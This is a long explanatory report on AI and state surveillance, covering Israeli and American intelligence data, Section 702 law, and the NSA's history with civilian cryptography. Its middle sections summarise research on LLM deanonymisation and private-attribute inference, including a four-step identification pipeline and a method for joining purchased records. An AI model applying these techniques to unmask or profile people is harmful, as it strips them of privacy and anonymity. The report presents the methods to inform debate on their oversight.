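Unit 8200 also depended on outside companies for storage. In August 2025, the same three outlets reported that it had been keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The outlets did not say whether the unit had used these recordings to train its model.

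+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked company documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. The Israeli unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store everyone's. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that the unit had concluded it lacked the infrastructure to hold a whole population's calls. Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both sides then built a separate area within Azure for the unit. Several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

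By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. If all of it were continuous speech, it would be about 2.4 trillion tokens, or a sixth of Llama 3's training set. The actual amount of speech is probably smaller, because other military units also bought storage from Microsoft and the documents don't show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

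Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the store to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Some sources said the store had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks, while one officer described searching it for an excuse when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good reason. Human Rights Watch (2025) called Israel's surveillance of Palestinians instrumental in crimes against humanity, including apartheid and persecution. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

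Microsoft's own review undercut that denial in September 2025. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), the company's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions because the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Associated Press had separately reported, in an article carried by Fortune, that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance.

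Microsoft does not open customers' files in such investigations, so its review examined its own accounts, documents and emails instead. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that nobody checked what the stored data contained. Claims about its contents still rely on the leaked documents and unnamed sources.

Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), left the findings unchanged. In it, Microsoft promised stricter checks before national security contracts. The company still sells the ministry other cloud and AI services, including translation. The report cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, so the unit may have kept the data even though it lost a supplier.

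### What a model keeps after the agency deletes a message

American agencies have been slower to train models on classified data. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported in 2026 that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on such data. Until then, models could read classified data but could not be trained on it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, admit company staff only if they had clearances, and test the method on unclassified material first.

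One obstacle is the deadline for deleting messages, usually about five years under Section 702, because a model trained on a message may still contain parts of it after the agency has erased the original. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of training passages in a model's weights, so that the model gives them a very high probability. To test for it, researchers usually take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens and see whether it produces the rest. A model that gives each remaining token a 99% chance will complete the passage about 60% of the time, while one that gives each a 50% chance will succeed less than once in a quadrillion attempts.

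Models memorise some of their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers got one commercial model to reproduce two entire novels almost word for word. Famous novels are an extreme case, because the web contains many copies and quotations of them, and repetition makes memorisation much more likely. A model will probably not memorise the exact words of a phone call that appears once in trillions of tokens, but it might still learn from the call that two people are cousins. A test for exact wording would miss this.

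Proving what a model has memorised is also hard, because a capable model can repeat a passage it never saw in training, for example by copying it from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers should compare training passages with similar ones from outside the training set, and claim memorisation only where the model gives a training passage a higher probability than the comparison would explain. To check an agency's model this way, an inspector would need similar intercepts that the agency had not trained on, and only the agency could provide them.

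An agency could easily meet a five-year deadline by deleting the whole model in time. It would lose little, because frontier models go out of date much sooner than that. Messages that it must remove at once, such as those it collected by mistake from someone inside the United States, are a bigger problem. Developers have methods for making a model "forget" particular material, but the only sure way is to retrain it without that material, which is very expensive for a large model.

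### One set of weights, many clearances

Agencies keep their most sensitive secrets in separate compartments, but a model trained on several compartments stores what it learned from all of them in the same weights. An analyst cleared for one compartment might therefore get an answer that depends on secrets from another. The model could reveal a secret without quoting any document, by treating one explanation as more likely than the public evidence justifies.

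An agency could limit the model to people with access to every compartment, but then few analysts could use it. It could train a separate model for each compartment, but that would split up the large store of data that was supposed to be its advantage. The more practical solution is to keep the most sensitive facts out of training and have the database check each user's clearance before releasing a file. This works well for facts, but an agency that wants a model to learn a skill from very secret material still has to restrict who can use that model.

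Training a model on secrets also makes theft of its weights more dangerous. A foreign spy who copied them could question the model indefinitely and might learn which subjects the agency had been listening to.

### May an agency train on what it collects?

American law has no clear answer on whether a model's weights count as a copy of the messages it was trained on. The rules on minimisation and deletion assume that information sits in a record that someone can find, mask or erase, and weights don't fit that description. If the weights count as a copy, an agency must apply the rules to the model. If they count as a new product, like a dictionary that a linguist has compiled from old intercepts, the agency may be able to keep them indefinitely. A translation model is fairly close to the dictionary, while a model that can answer questions about a particular person in Chicago is much closer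 to a copy.

The purpose of training also matters, because President Biden's 2022 order on bulk data lists the permitted purposes for using it. Government lawyers could argue that improving a model's Arabic serves one of these, such as countering terrorism. Critics could reply that almost any improvement to an agency's software would then qualify, which would make the list meaningless.

### The exchanges ordered in June 2026

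In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump told the agencies to share more of their data and models with one another. Section 4(f) gave the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of war and energy, and the NSA's director 120 days, until October 3, to start "joint AI data and model exchanges". The exchanges are to serve tasks that the agencies have in common and must be accessible from several enclaves (separate secure networks). The NSA's director is included because he also oversees the security of the government's classified systems.

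The memorandum gives no design for the exchanges. They would probably work like a shared catalogue, in which one agency offers a transcription model or a set of labelled satellite images and others use it instead of making their own. There is no public sign yet that the exchanges have begun. The president also ordered a classified annex, so some of the instructions may never become public.

The exchanges could reduce duplication and bring together small collections of rare material, such as recordings in a language that few analysts speak. They aren't a plan to build better models than the companies do. Under section 2(b), agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

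Privacy groups doubt that the safeguards are strong enough. Section 2(d) forbids agencies to develop or use AI for unlawful surveillance and directs them to respect civil liberties, but EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the language on rights "lip service". Section 4(f) applies only where existing legal powers allow, so an agency cannot use an exchange to get raw messages that the surveillance court has barred it from holding. It is much less clear whether it could get a model that another agency had trained on those messages.

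## What does AI change about surveillance?

Intelligence agencies gain more from having models read their data than from training models on it. For decades they have collected far more than their staff could read or listen to, so the number of analysts limited how much surveillance they could do. Language models remove much of that limit and make it easier to work out who wrote an anonymous message. They also raise the legal question of whether a machine that goes through everyone's messages has searched for anyone, which seldom came up when people did the reading.

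### Why analysts were the limit

Under a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. If each of the roughly 400,000 people who live there spoke on the phone for 10 minutes a day, the NSA would have needed more than 8,000 people listening for eight hours a day to hear it all. An agency with that many recordings can listen to only a few of them, which it usually picks by phone number.

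Traditional search software mainly matches exact words, using an index that lists every document containing a given word. A search for "protest" therefore misses a message that says "everyone to the square at noon". Newer software uses a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It does the same to the analyst's request and finds the texts whose numbers are closest. A model can then summarise those texts. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, argues that classified tools at the NSA and CIA probably work much like this.

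The American Civil Liberties Union, which sued for records on the NSA's use of AI, says the agency already uses it to help process languages, gather information on foreign governments and monitor its own analysts, according to Common Dreams.

### What it costs to read a country

Suppose an agency holds 10,000 words a day from one person's calls, messages and emails. This is a generous figure, since a person speaks about 1,500 words in 10 minutes of phone calls.

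10,000 words × 365 days = 3.65 million words a year

3.65 million words ÷ 250 words a minute = 14,600 minutes, or about 243 hours

A full-time reader would need six weeks to read it. The same text is about 4.9 million tokens for a model. AI companies charge by the token, and their prices differ widely and change often, so the table uses three round prices, from a small model's to a highly capable one's. The last column scales the cost to 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States.

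| Reader | One person's year | A country's year |
|---|---|---|
| Human at $30 an hour | $7,300 | $2.4 trillion |
| Model at $5 per million tokens | $24 | $8 billion |
| Model at $1 per million tokens | $5 | $1.6 billion |
| Model at 10 cents per million tokens | 49 cents | $160 million |

Reading on this scale would take 40 million people working full time. The American government spends a little over $100 billion a year on intelligence, so it could afford any of the models. It could also have the cheapest model read everything and pass 1% of it to the most expensive one, for a total of about $240 million.

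Commercial prices are only a rough guide, because an agency has to run models on its own machines to read classified data. The number of chips needed is a better measure. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations to read one token, and the country's text comes to 1.6 quadrillion tokens a year. Reading it all would take about 25,000 of the chips described earlier, running all year, which is a quarter of the number in the training example. A model a tenth of the size would need about 2,500.

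These sums leave out the cost of transcription, storage and the staff who would act on the results. They also cover only text the agency already has, and no American agency may lawfully collect everything Americans write. But until recently the cost of reading limited surveillance even where the law allowed it, and AI has removed most of that limit.

### Guessing private facts from ordinary writing

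A model can also infer things that a writer never states. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of this ability. The researchers gave several models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight facts about each author: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 got 84.6% of them right on its first guess. People had labelled the profiles by hand, so the result shows that a model can match a careful reader, but not that it can find things no reader could. Neither removing identifying details from the text nor the models' safety training prevented the guessing.

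GPT-4 is now several generations old. A 2025 system called AutoProfiler used four cooperating AI agents to collect personal facts from anonymous accounts automatically. Its developers reported 85% to 92% accuracy, but they still had to search by hand for the real people behind the accounts.

*InferPriv* (2026) sets a harder test, in which the attacking model sees a single message sent with the help of an AI assistant and may make up to three guesses at a private trait of the writer. Guessing that the writer needs transport does not count, because that is a request, not a trait. The model must also avoid confusing the writer with a relative. This would matter a great deal in real surveillance, since someone who writes about chemotherapy may be arranging it for a parent.

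### Putting names to anonymous accounts

A profile is more useful to an agency if it leads to a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do all the work of finding one. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and usernames, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person and let it search the web. The agent identified 226 of them correctly, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that these users had never tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most anonymous people would be.

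They also tested the agent on interviews that had actually been anonymized. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with names and some other details removed. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and seems to have got nine right and two wrong. The researchers had no answer key, so they had to judge the matches themselves.

To work on a larger scale, they built a system with four steps:

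1. A model reads a person's posts and extracts clues, such as jobs, cities and interests.
2. Software turns the clues into numbers and finds the most similar profiles in a large pool.
3. A model picks the best match from this shortlist, and in some tests a stronger model checks it.
4. The system scores its confidence and gives an answer only above a chosen level.

The table shows how many people the system identified when the researchers set that level so that 99% of its answers were right. The older method adapts one that researchers used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

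| Test | Size of pool | Identified by the new system | Identified by the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users' earlier comments to their later ones | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |
| Reddit users across different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

The system did badly on the film forums because it had only people's opinions of films to work with, and about half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% accuracy, it identified 3.1% of the users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Lermen and colleagues project that it would still identify 35% to 45% in pools of a million people at that accuracy, though they call one of these extrapolations coarse.

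An agency often doesn't need this technique, because it can order an American email provider to say who owns an account. The technique is more useful against services that keep no records or ignore American orders. It could also undo the masking of Americans' names in NSA reports. An article in Just Security warns that a model reading a set of reports could work out a hidden name without anyone requesting it and without leaving an obvious record. The danger is plausible, but the evidence from formal documents is weaker than the evidence from forums. In one study that Lermen and colleagues cite, even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

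### Joining purchased records

Records with no writing in them can reveal just as much. Suppose an agency buys three files with the names removed:

- The location file shows a phone that spends every night at one house, and property records supply the owner's name.
- The payment file shows that one card bought coffee at 8:10 on Monday and petrol at 6:30 on Tuesday. Thirty phones were in the café at the time and five were at the petrol station, but only one was at both. The card and the phone therefore probably belong to the same person.
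- The browsing file carries the same advertising number as the phone, so it joins the other two directly.

Each record by itself could have a trivial explanation. A stop at a cancer clinic could be a delivery, a payment to a pharmacy could be for toothpaste, and a search for a drug's side effects could be curiosity. If all three come from the same person in the same week, that person is probably ill.

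People joined files in this way before language models existed. A 2013 study found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Language models reduce the human work involved. They can match files that use different formats, guess the reason for a visit and write up the result for everyone in the file instead of for one suspect.

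Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument in February 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms. Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* quotes him as saying that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. Amodei had an interest in winning the dispute, but the argument is sound. It rests more on reasoning than on published tests, since all the experiments described above used text.

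Intelligence agencies also get such records from sources other than brokers. According to Just Security, the CIA has run bulk collection programmes abroad that included Americans' financial records.

### Why an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people

An agency that can read everyone's messages may want to use them to find people it doesn't yet suspect. Suppose 3,000 of a country's 330 million people are planning attacks, and a model flags 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. That would be remarkably accurate.

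3,000 × 99% = 2,970 planners flagged

329,997,000 × 0.1% ≈ 330,000 innocent people flagged

Fewer than one in 100 of the people the model flags is planning anything. The model is accurate, but planners are so rare that even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

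An agency can reduce false alarms by making the model flag only the clearest cases, though it will then miss more planners. Lermen and colleagues estimated this trade-off for their own system. They calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match in the pool, the system could still identify 9% of those who did, with 90% of its answers right. In a million searches, that means finding nine of the 100 people who have a match and naming about one wrong person. But the researchers had only 5,000 people without a match to test on, which is too few to establish an error rate of one in a million, and anyone selling a detector for rare threats faces the same difficulty.

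### What follow-up checks can repair

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if it uses different evidence. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about 2,940 planners and 330 innocent people remain flagged, so about nine in ten of those flagged are planners. A second model reading the same messages would help much less, because it would probably wrongly flag the same crime novelist or scholar of terrorism.

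Human review is also affordable. Spending one hour on each of the 333,000 people flagged would take about 170 analysts for a year, so the false alarms don't make such a system useless to an agency, as critics of mass surveillance sometimes suggest they do. They do harm innocent people, because a stranger has to read their messages to clear them. Reviewing the flagged people also can't find the 30 planners the model missed, and analysts may trust a model's confident explanation too readily.

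A deeper problem is that nobody could measure the 99%. Just Security points out that if a model flags someone who never carries out an attack, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped the person. An agency can estimate its false-alarm rate fairly well, because almost everyone is innocent and it can count the flags. To measure the share of planners the model catches, the agency would need a large group of known planners who resemble the unknown ones. Tasks with a checkable answer, such as spotting a missile site in a photograph, don't have this problem.

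American intelligence standards require analysts to cite the source of each claim and separate what they know from what they infer. A model's general impression of a person doesn't meet these standards. A system that quotes the messages behind what it concludes comes closer, because a reviewer can read them and disagree with the conclusion.

### Does a model that reads everything make a query?

Section 702's main safeguards for Americans whose messages are already in the store apply to queries. The law, which was written with people typing searches in mind, defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve messages, or data about them, from the store.

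In 2023 the NSA changed its rules so that "processing" would not count as a query, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the change. An official summary, *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, describes processing as making data intelligible or organising it, for example by labelling or indexing, before an analyst runs a query. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, an action is not processing if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if the machine itself uses the information for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention. The court gave the example of an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list with no human involved. In the court's view, then, a machine's actions can invade someone's privacy even if no person has read the messages.

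A year later the court approved a CIA system that mines messages as they arrive but returns results only when an analyst submits a query. The court has published no ruling specifically on language models. The table applies the court's reasoning to four ways of using a language model.

| Use of the model | Probable status |
|---|---|
| It translates and labels every message, and nobody sees the results | Processing, so the query rules don't apply |
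| An analyst asks it for everything about a named American | A query about an American, with the extra checks |
| An analyst asks it who is organising a protest, and the answer includes an American | A query, but perhaps without the extra checks, because nobody typed the American's name |
| It searches on its own initiative and sends names to investigators | A query, which needs a factual justification before it begins |

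The protest case worries critics most. In Ball (2026), *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance*, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center says a model could analyse the whole Section 702 database, including the messages of every American in it, and the administration could argue that it had not searched for any of those Americans. She says this would avoid all of the "extremely minimal" restrictions in current law. The article was published on December 9, as congressional leaders were trying to attach the renewal of Section 702 to a larger bill.

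That goes slightly further than the published rulings support. The analyst's request would still be a query, so it would need a foreign intelligence purpose, a recorded reason and terms that were not too broad. But prior approval, the public count and the audits of FBI searches all depend on someone recognising that the query concerns an American. The warning is hard to dismiss because the "filtering tools" that the court objected to in March 2026 were much simpler software and exposed the same weakness.

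The agencies answer that people check compliance. Officials inspect the agencies' work every 60 days, in addition to reviews by the Justice Department and the court. In April 2026 the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that agencies followed the targeting rules more than 99.8% of the time, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026). This is a good record on choosing foreigners to monitor, but the figure doesn't measure what happens to the messages afterwards. Inspectors also depend on logs. A model can write and refine its own search terms, so one request might set off thousands of searches. If the logs show an inspector only the request, the inspector can't tell whose messages the model read.

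The problem also affects the proposed reforms. Restore the Fourth (2026), a campaign group, argues that AI tools make the debate over warrants for individual queries look outdated, since a government agent can prompt a model without naming anyone. Goitein told The American Prospect (2026) that Congress needs to redefine "query". One solution is to require a court order whenever a result contains an American's messages, however the agent phrased the request. Rep. Jim Himes's proposal to require an order for opening results could be adapted to do this, though it covers only FBI searches about an American.

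### Other rules written for filing cabinets

Models also weaken the five-year deadline for deleting messages, which exempts those with intelligence value. A senior official must approve some of these exemptions. Until now, analysts have had time to assess only a small part of the stored messages. A model could write a plausible justification for keeping every one, and an official who received a million justifications could review few of them before signing.

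In November 2024 ODNI issued interim guidance on how the rules for Executive Order 12333 apply to AI. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that, under the guidance, buying a commercial model does not count as collecting the data it was trained on, but an agency that trains the model further on protected data must follow the usual rules on retention and queries. Feldman approves of the first rule but doubts the second can work, because a model's weights aren't separate records.

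Safeguards are weakest for data collected under that order. Just Security notes that the FBI has no specific rules for searching this data for information about Americans, only a general duty to have a valid purpose and obey the law. No court reviews these searches, so it matters less whether a model reading the data counts as a search.

Some of the relevant law may also be secret. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden has warned about a classified opinion separate from the March ruling on filtering tools. EPIC is suing ODNI to obtain the March ruling. Just Security's list of questions for Congress includes whether the surveillance court has received a full description of the AI systems now operating under Section 702, and there is no public answer.

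### Could AI make surveillance less intrusive?

There is a serious argument that AI could make surveillance less intrusive. An analyst who wants 20 relevant messages from a foreign target's account may have to open 10,000, including family news and messages from American friends. If a model reads them first and passes on 50, no human sees the other 9,950. A model could also hide Americans' names before the analyst opens anything. The surveillance court found in 2023 that automated processing intrudes less than human review and may even increase privacy. It noted that an NSA system for narrowing data gave analysts smaller sets that were less likely to contain Americans' information.

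This argument assumes that an unread message does its author no harm. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes the Section 702 database as "a sort of primordial vat" where messages stay anonymous until a query retrieves them. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* turns this idea into a test under which a machine's work deserves close legal scrutiny only when it makes private information observable outside the system, either by showing it to someone or by acting on it. The test is sensible and would cover the no-fly list. It is less reassuring about a model that gives everyone a risk score without anyone seeing or acting on the scores, because a later government could decide to look at them.

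The benefit also depends on what agencies do with the time they save. If a model cuts the reading for each target by 99% and the agency keeps the same number of targets, analysts read far fewer private messages. If analysts instead read as much as before, the agency can monitor 100 times as many targets, and it also stores the messages that other people send to those targets. The number of Section 702 targets rose by a fifth in 2025, though no public evidence shows whether AI contributed.

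## How did agencies respond to earlier private technology that threatened their advantage?

The closest precedent for frontier AI is civilian cryptography. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on codes. Banks, computer companies and universities then began designing strong ciphers, which threatened the NSA's ability to read foreign messages. Over the next 25 years, the agency tried to shape, delay and get around this work. It slowed the spread of strong encryption, especially in exported products, but could not stop it. American agencies had more success getting messages from the companies that carried or stored them.

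### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1971 Lloyds Bank asked IBM about protecting the messages from its cash machines. Two years later the National Bureau of Standards, which set computing standards for the American government, asked companies to propose a cipher for unclassified data. The bureau chose IBM's design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Because the bureau had asked the NSA to help judge the proposals, the agency had a say in a cipher that banks would use for the next two decades.

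Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1998), a partly declassified internal NSA history, describes a disagreement over whether the agency should help with the encryption standard. One side argued that protecting American communications mattered more in the long run than reading foreign ones. After deciding to help, the agency looked for ways to limit the damage to its codebreaking. A single popular standard might drive out competing ciphers and leave fewer to break, and a short key would make the standard easier to attack.

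A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
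| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine of roughly that speed for less than $250,000. It found a DES key in 56 hours. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reports that most experts at a 1976 government workshop had expected such a machine to cost $10 million to $12 million and to need between six months and ten years.

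Critics also suspected the NSA of planting a secret weakness, because IBM would not fully explain the cipher's eight lookup tables. Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM had designed the tables to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack it knew about by 1974 but that academics published only around 1990. The attacker has a machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the difference spreads through the cipher. Both messages are encrypted with the same key, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares the inputs to each table. IBM designed the tables so that a predicted difference had at most a one-in-four chance of surviving each table it reached. After 20 tables, the attacker's odds are below one in a trillion. IBM kept this secret after talks with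 the NSA, because the attack worked against many other ciphers.

Accounts differ on how much the NSA contributed to the tables. Coppersmith credits IBM's team, but an NSA official said in 2011 that the agency had changed the tables without adding a back door (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011). The Senate committee found that the agency had indirectly helped with the tables and had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, but had not tampered with the design.

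A short key and strong tables make sense together because an attacker with no shortcut has to try every key, which in the 1970s required a machine that very few organisations besides the NSA could have built. Inman, who ran the agency from 1977, later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was to protect people and companies from everyone except a country with a dedicated code-breaking effort. But publishing the cipher gave outsiders a serious design to study. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the bureau's successor, NIST, quotes the view that nothing did more to spur civilian code-breaking.

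### GCHQ's secret discovery

A cipher like DES requires both sides to share a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that removes this requirement, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced a practical version, RSA, whose security relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers.

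GCHQ had discovered public-key cryptography before the academics did. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* explains that Ellis proposed the possibility as early as 1970, and that GCHQ kept the three men's work secret until 1997. Cocks found what was essentially RSA in 1973. Diffie has accepted GCHQ's claim, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports. GCHQ kept its secret for 27 years, but it was only about six years ahead of the academics on the idea and four on the practical version.

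The NSA could have slowed the academics a little, but it reviewed and approved Rivest's application for a government grant. According to the agency's own history, the application was so general that nobody spotted the threat.

### The letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's work and was about to host a conference on cryptography. Meyer warned that publishing such papers could break the laws on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but *Science* magazine discovered where he worked.

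Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal, but warned Hellman that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay his fine or serve a jail sentence for him. Because a professor could better survive a long court case, Hellman presented his students' papers at the conference that October while the students stood on the stage, and the government took no action.

The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had sent the letter without authorisation. Johnson agrees, but adds that the NSA was already considering using arms export rules to stop publication, and that Meyer had been pushing the idea internally. The researchers were therefore right to think that someone at the agency wanted to silence them.

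Patent law gave agencies a more direct way to restrict private technology. At a defence agency's request, the Patent Office could order inventors to keep their work secret. Inventors who disobeyed faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. In 1978 the office sent such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. It did not justify the order, give an end date or mention any right of appeal (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

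Two NSA directorates opposed the scrambler order, if a reader's comment under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes the agency's paper accurately. By the same account, one official argued that similar techniques were already public, but Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

Few outsiders ever received such an order. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981) records 243 orders among 107,409 patent applications in fiscal year 1979, and 200 of the inventions under those orders already carried secrecy markings when they reached the patent office.

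### Inman's campaign

Bobby Inman became the NSA's director just as Meyer sent his letter. A panel of senior staff told him he could do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers to cooperate voluntarily. He sought a law first, and his lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for offenders. Hellman compared the bill to the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed after the Manhattan Project to keep bomb designs secret. But Congress wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade, and the bill never became law.

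Inman then visited Berkeley, where he and a hostile group of professors talked past each other for an hour. The mood changed when the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues how they would deal with the problem if Inman were telling the truth. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director, arguing that uncontrolled publication posed "serious dangers" to the country.

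A group of academics and an NSA lawyer eventually agreed on a voluntary system. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as secrecy allowed. An author who objected could appeal to five reviewers, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to submit a paper or follow the advice. Davida was the only member to vote against the plan, partly because he feared it would become compulsory.

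By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found problems in two, which it settled with their authors. Wallerstein reports that the agency still worried about a "blockbuster" paper slipping through. The review system lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it broke down because civilian uses of cryptography had multiplied so much.

The NSA also tried to influence researchers through their funding. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, that work proposed by Adleman and Rivest could harm national security. It invited both men to discuss NSA funding instead. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his results. The foundation funded both men anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to report anything that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days before publishing it. Inman had more success with the Office of Naval Research, which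 promised to coordinate future cryptography grants with the NSA.

Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than he had feared. He also said that if he faced the same decision again, he would be more interested in how quickly strong encryption could protect companies' secrets. He had seen foreign hackers steal parts of the design for the F-35 fighter jet.

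### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011) writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative and that the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it, partly by agreeing to buy a large number of the new devices at more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

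The alternative used the Clipper chip, which the government unveiled in April 1993. The chip contained a strong secret cipher designed by the NSA, and its maker gave the government a copy of each chip's unique key. Two agencies would each hold one share of this key, and both shares were needed to use it. At the start of a call, the chip also sent the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with a wiretap could collect the two shares, decrypt the call's key and listen.

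Clipper was voluntary, and Americans could legally use any encryption they liked at home. But export law, which classed encryption as a weapon, pressured companies to adopt it. They could sell products that used Clipper abroad, but would not get a licence for products with a cipher the NSA couldn't break. Few companies wanted to make one product for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else.

The NSA gave Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, a related chip and permission to publish his findings. In 1994 he found that the safeguard against sending a false version of the locked key was too weak, so a user could use the strong cipher without giving investigators a way in. *The New York Times* put the story on its front page.

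Blaze doubts that Clipper would have succeeded with a better design. The store of keys would have been a tempting target for spies, criminals had no reason to buy a phone that the police could tap, and companies could by then encrypt cheaply in software without a special chip. AT&T was the only company to release a full product. The government tried several similar schemes under the name "key recovery" before giving up at the end of the decade.

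In 2010, American authorities encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and got the evidence in all six cases. Investigators could often take messages from a computer or phone before they were encrypted or after they were decrypted. Encrypted messaging apps have since become far more common, so the 2010 figures are a poor guide to the present.

### The end of the export controls

In 1981, before Clipper, the presidents of Stanford, MIT and three other institutions wrote to the government to protest attempts to extend restrictions under the same export law to universities. The letter is printed in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). By the 1990s, the law mostly affected software, and many American companies sold versions of their software with 40-bit keys abroad. At the speed in the table above, trying every 40-bit key takes about 12 seconds.

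In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook that contained encryption code, but not a disk holding the same code. Karn sued and lost in a district court. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who needed a licence to publish his own encryption program, also sued. In his case, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel held that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The full court then withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, so the ruling never became binding. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects code.

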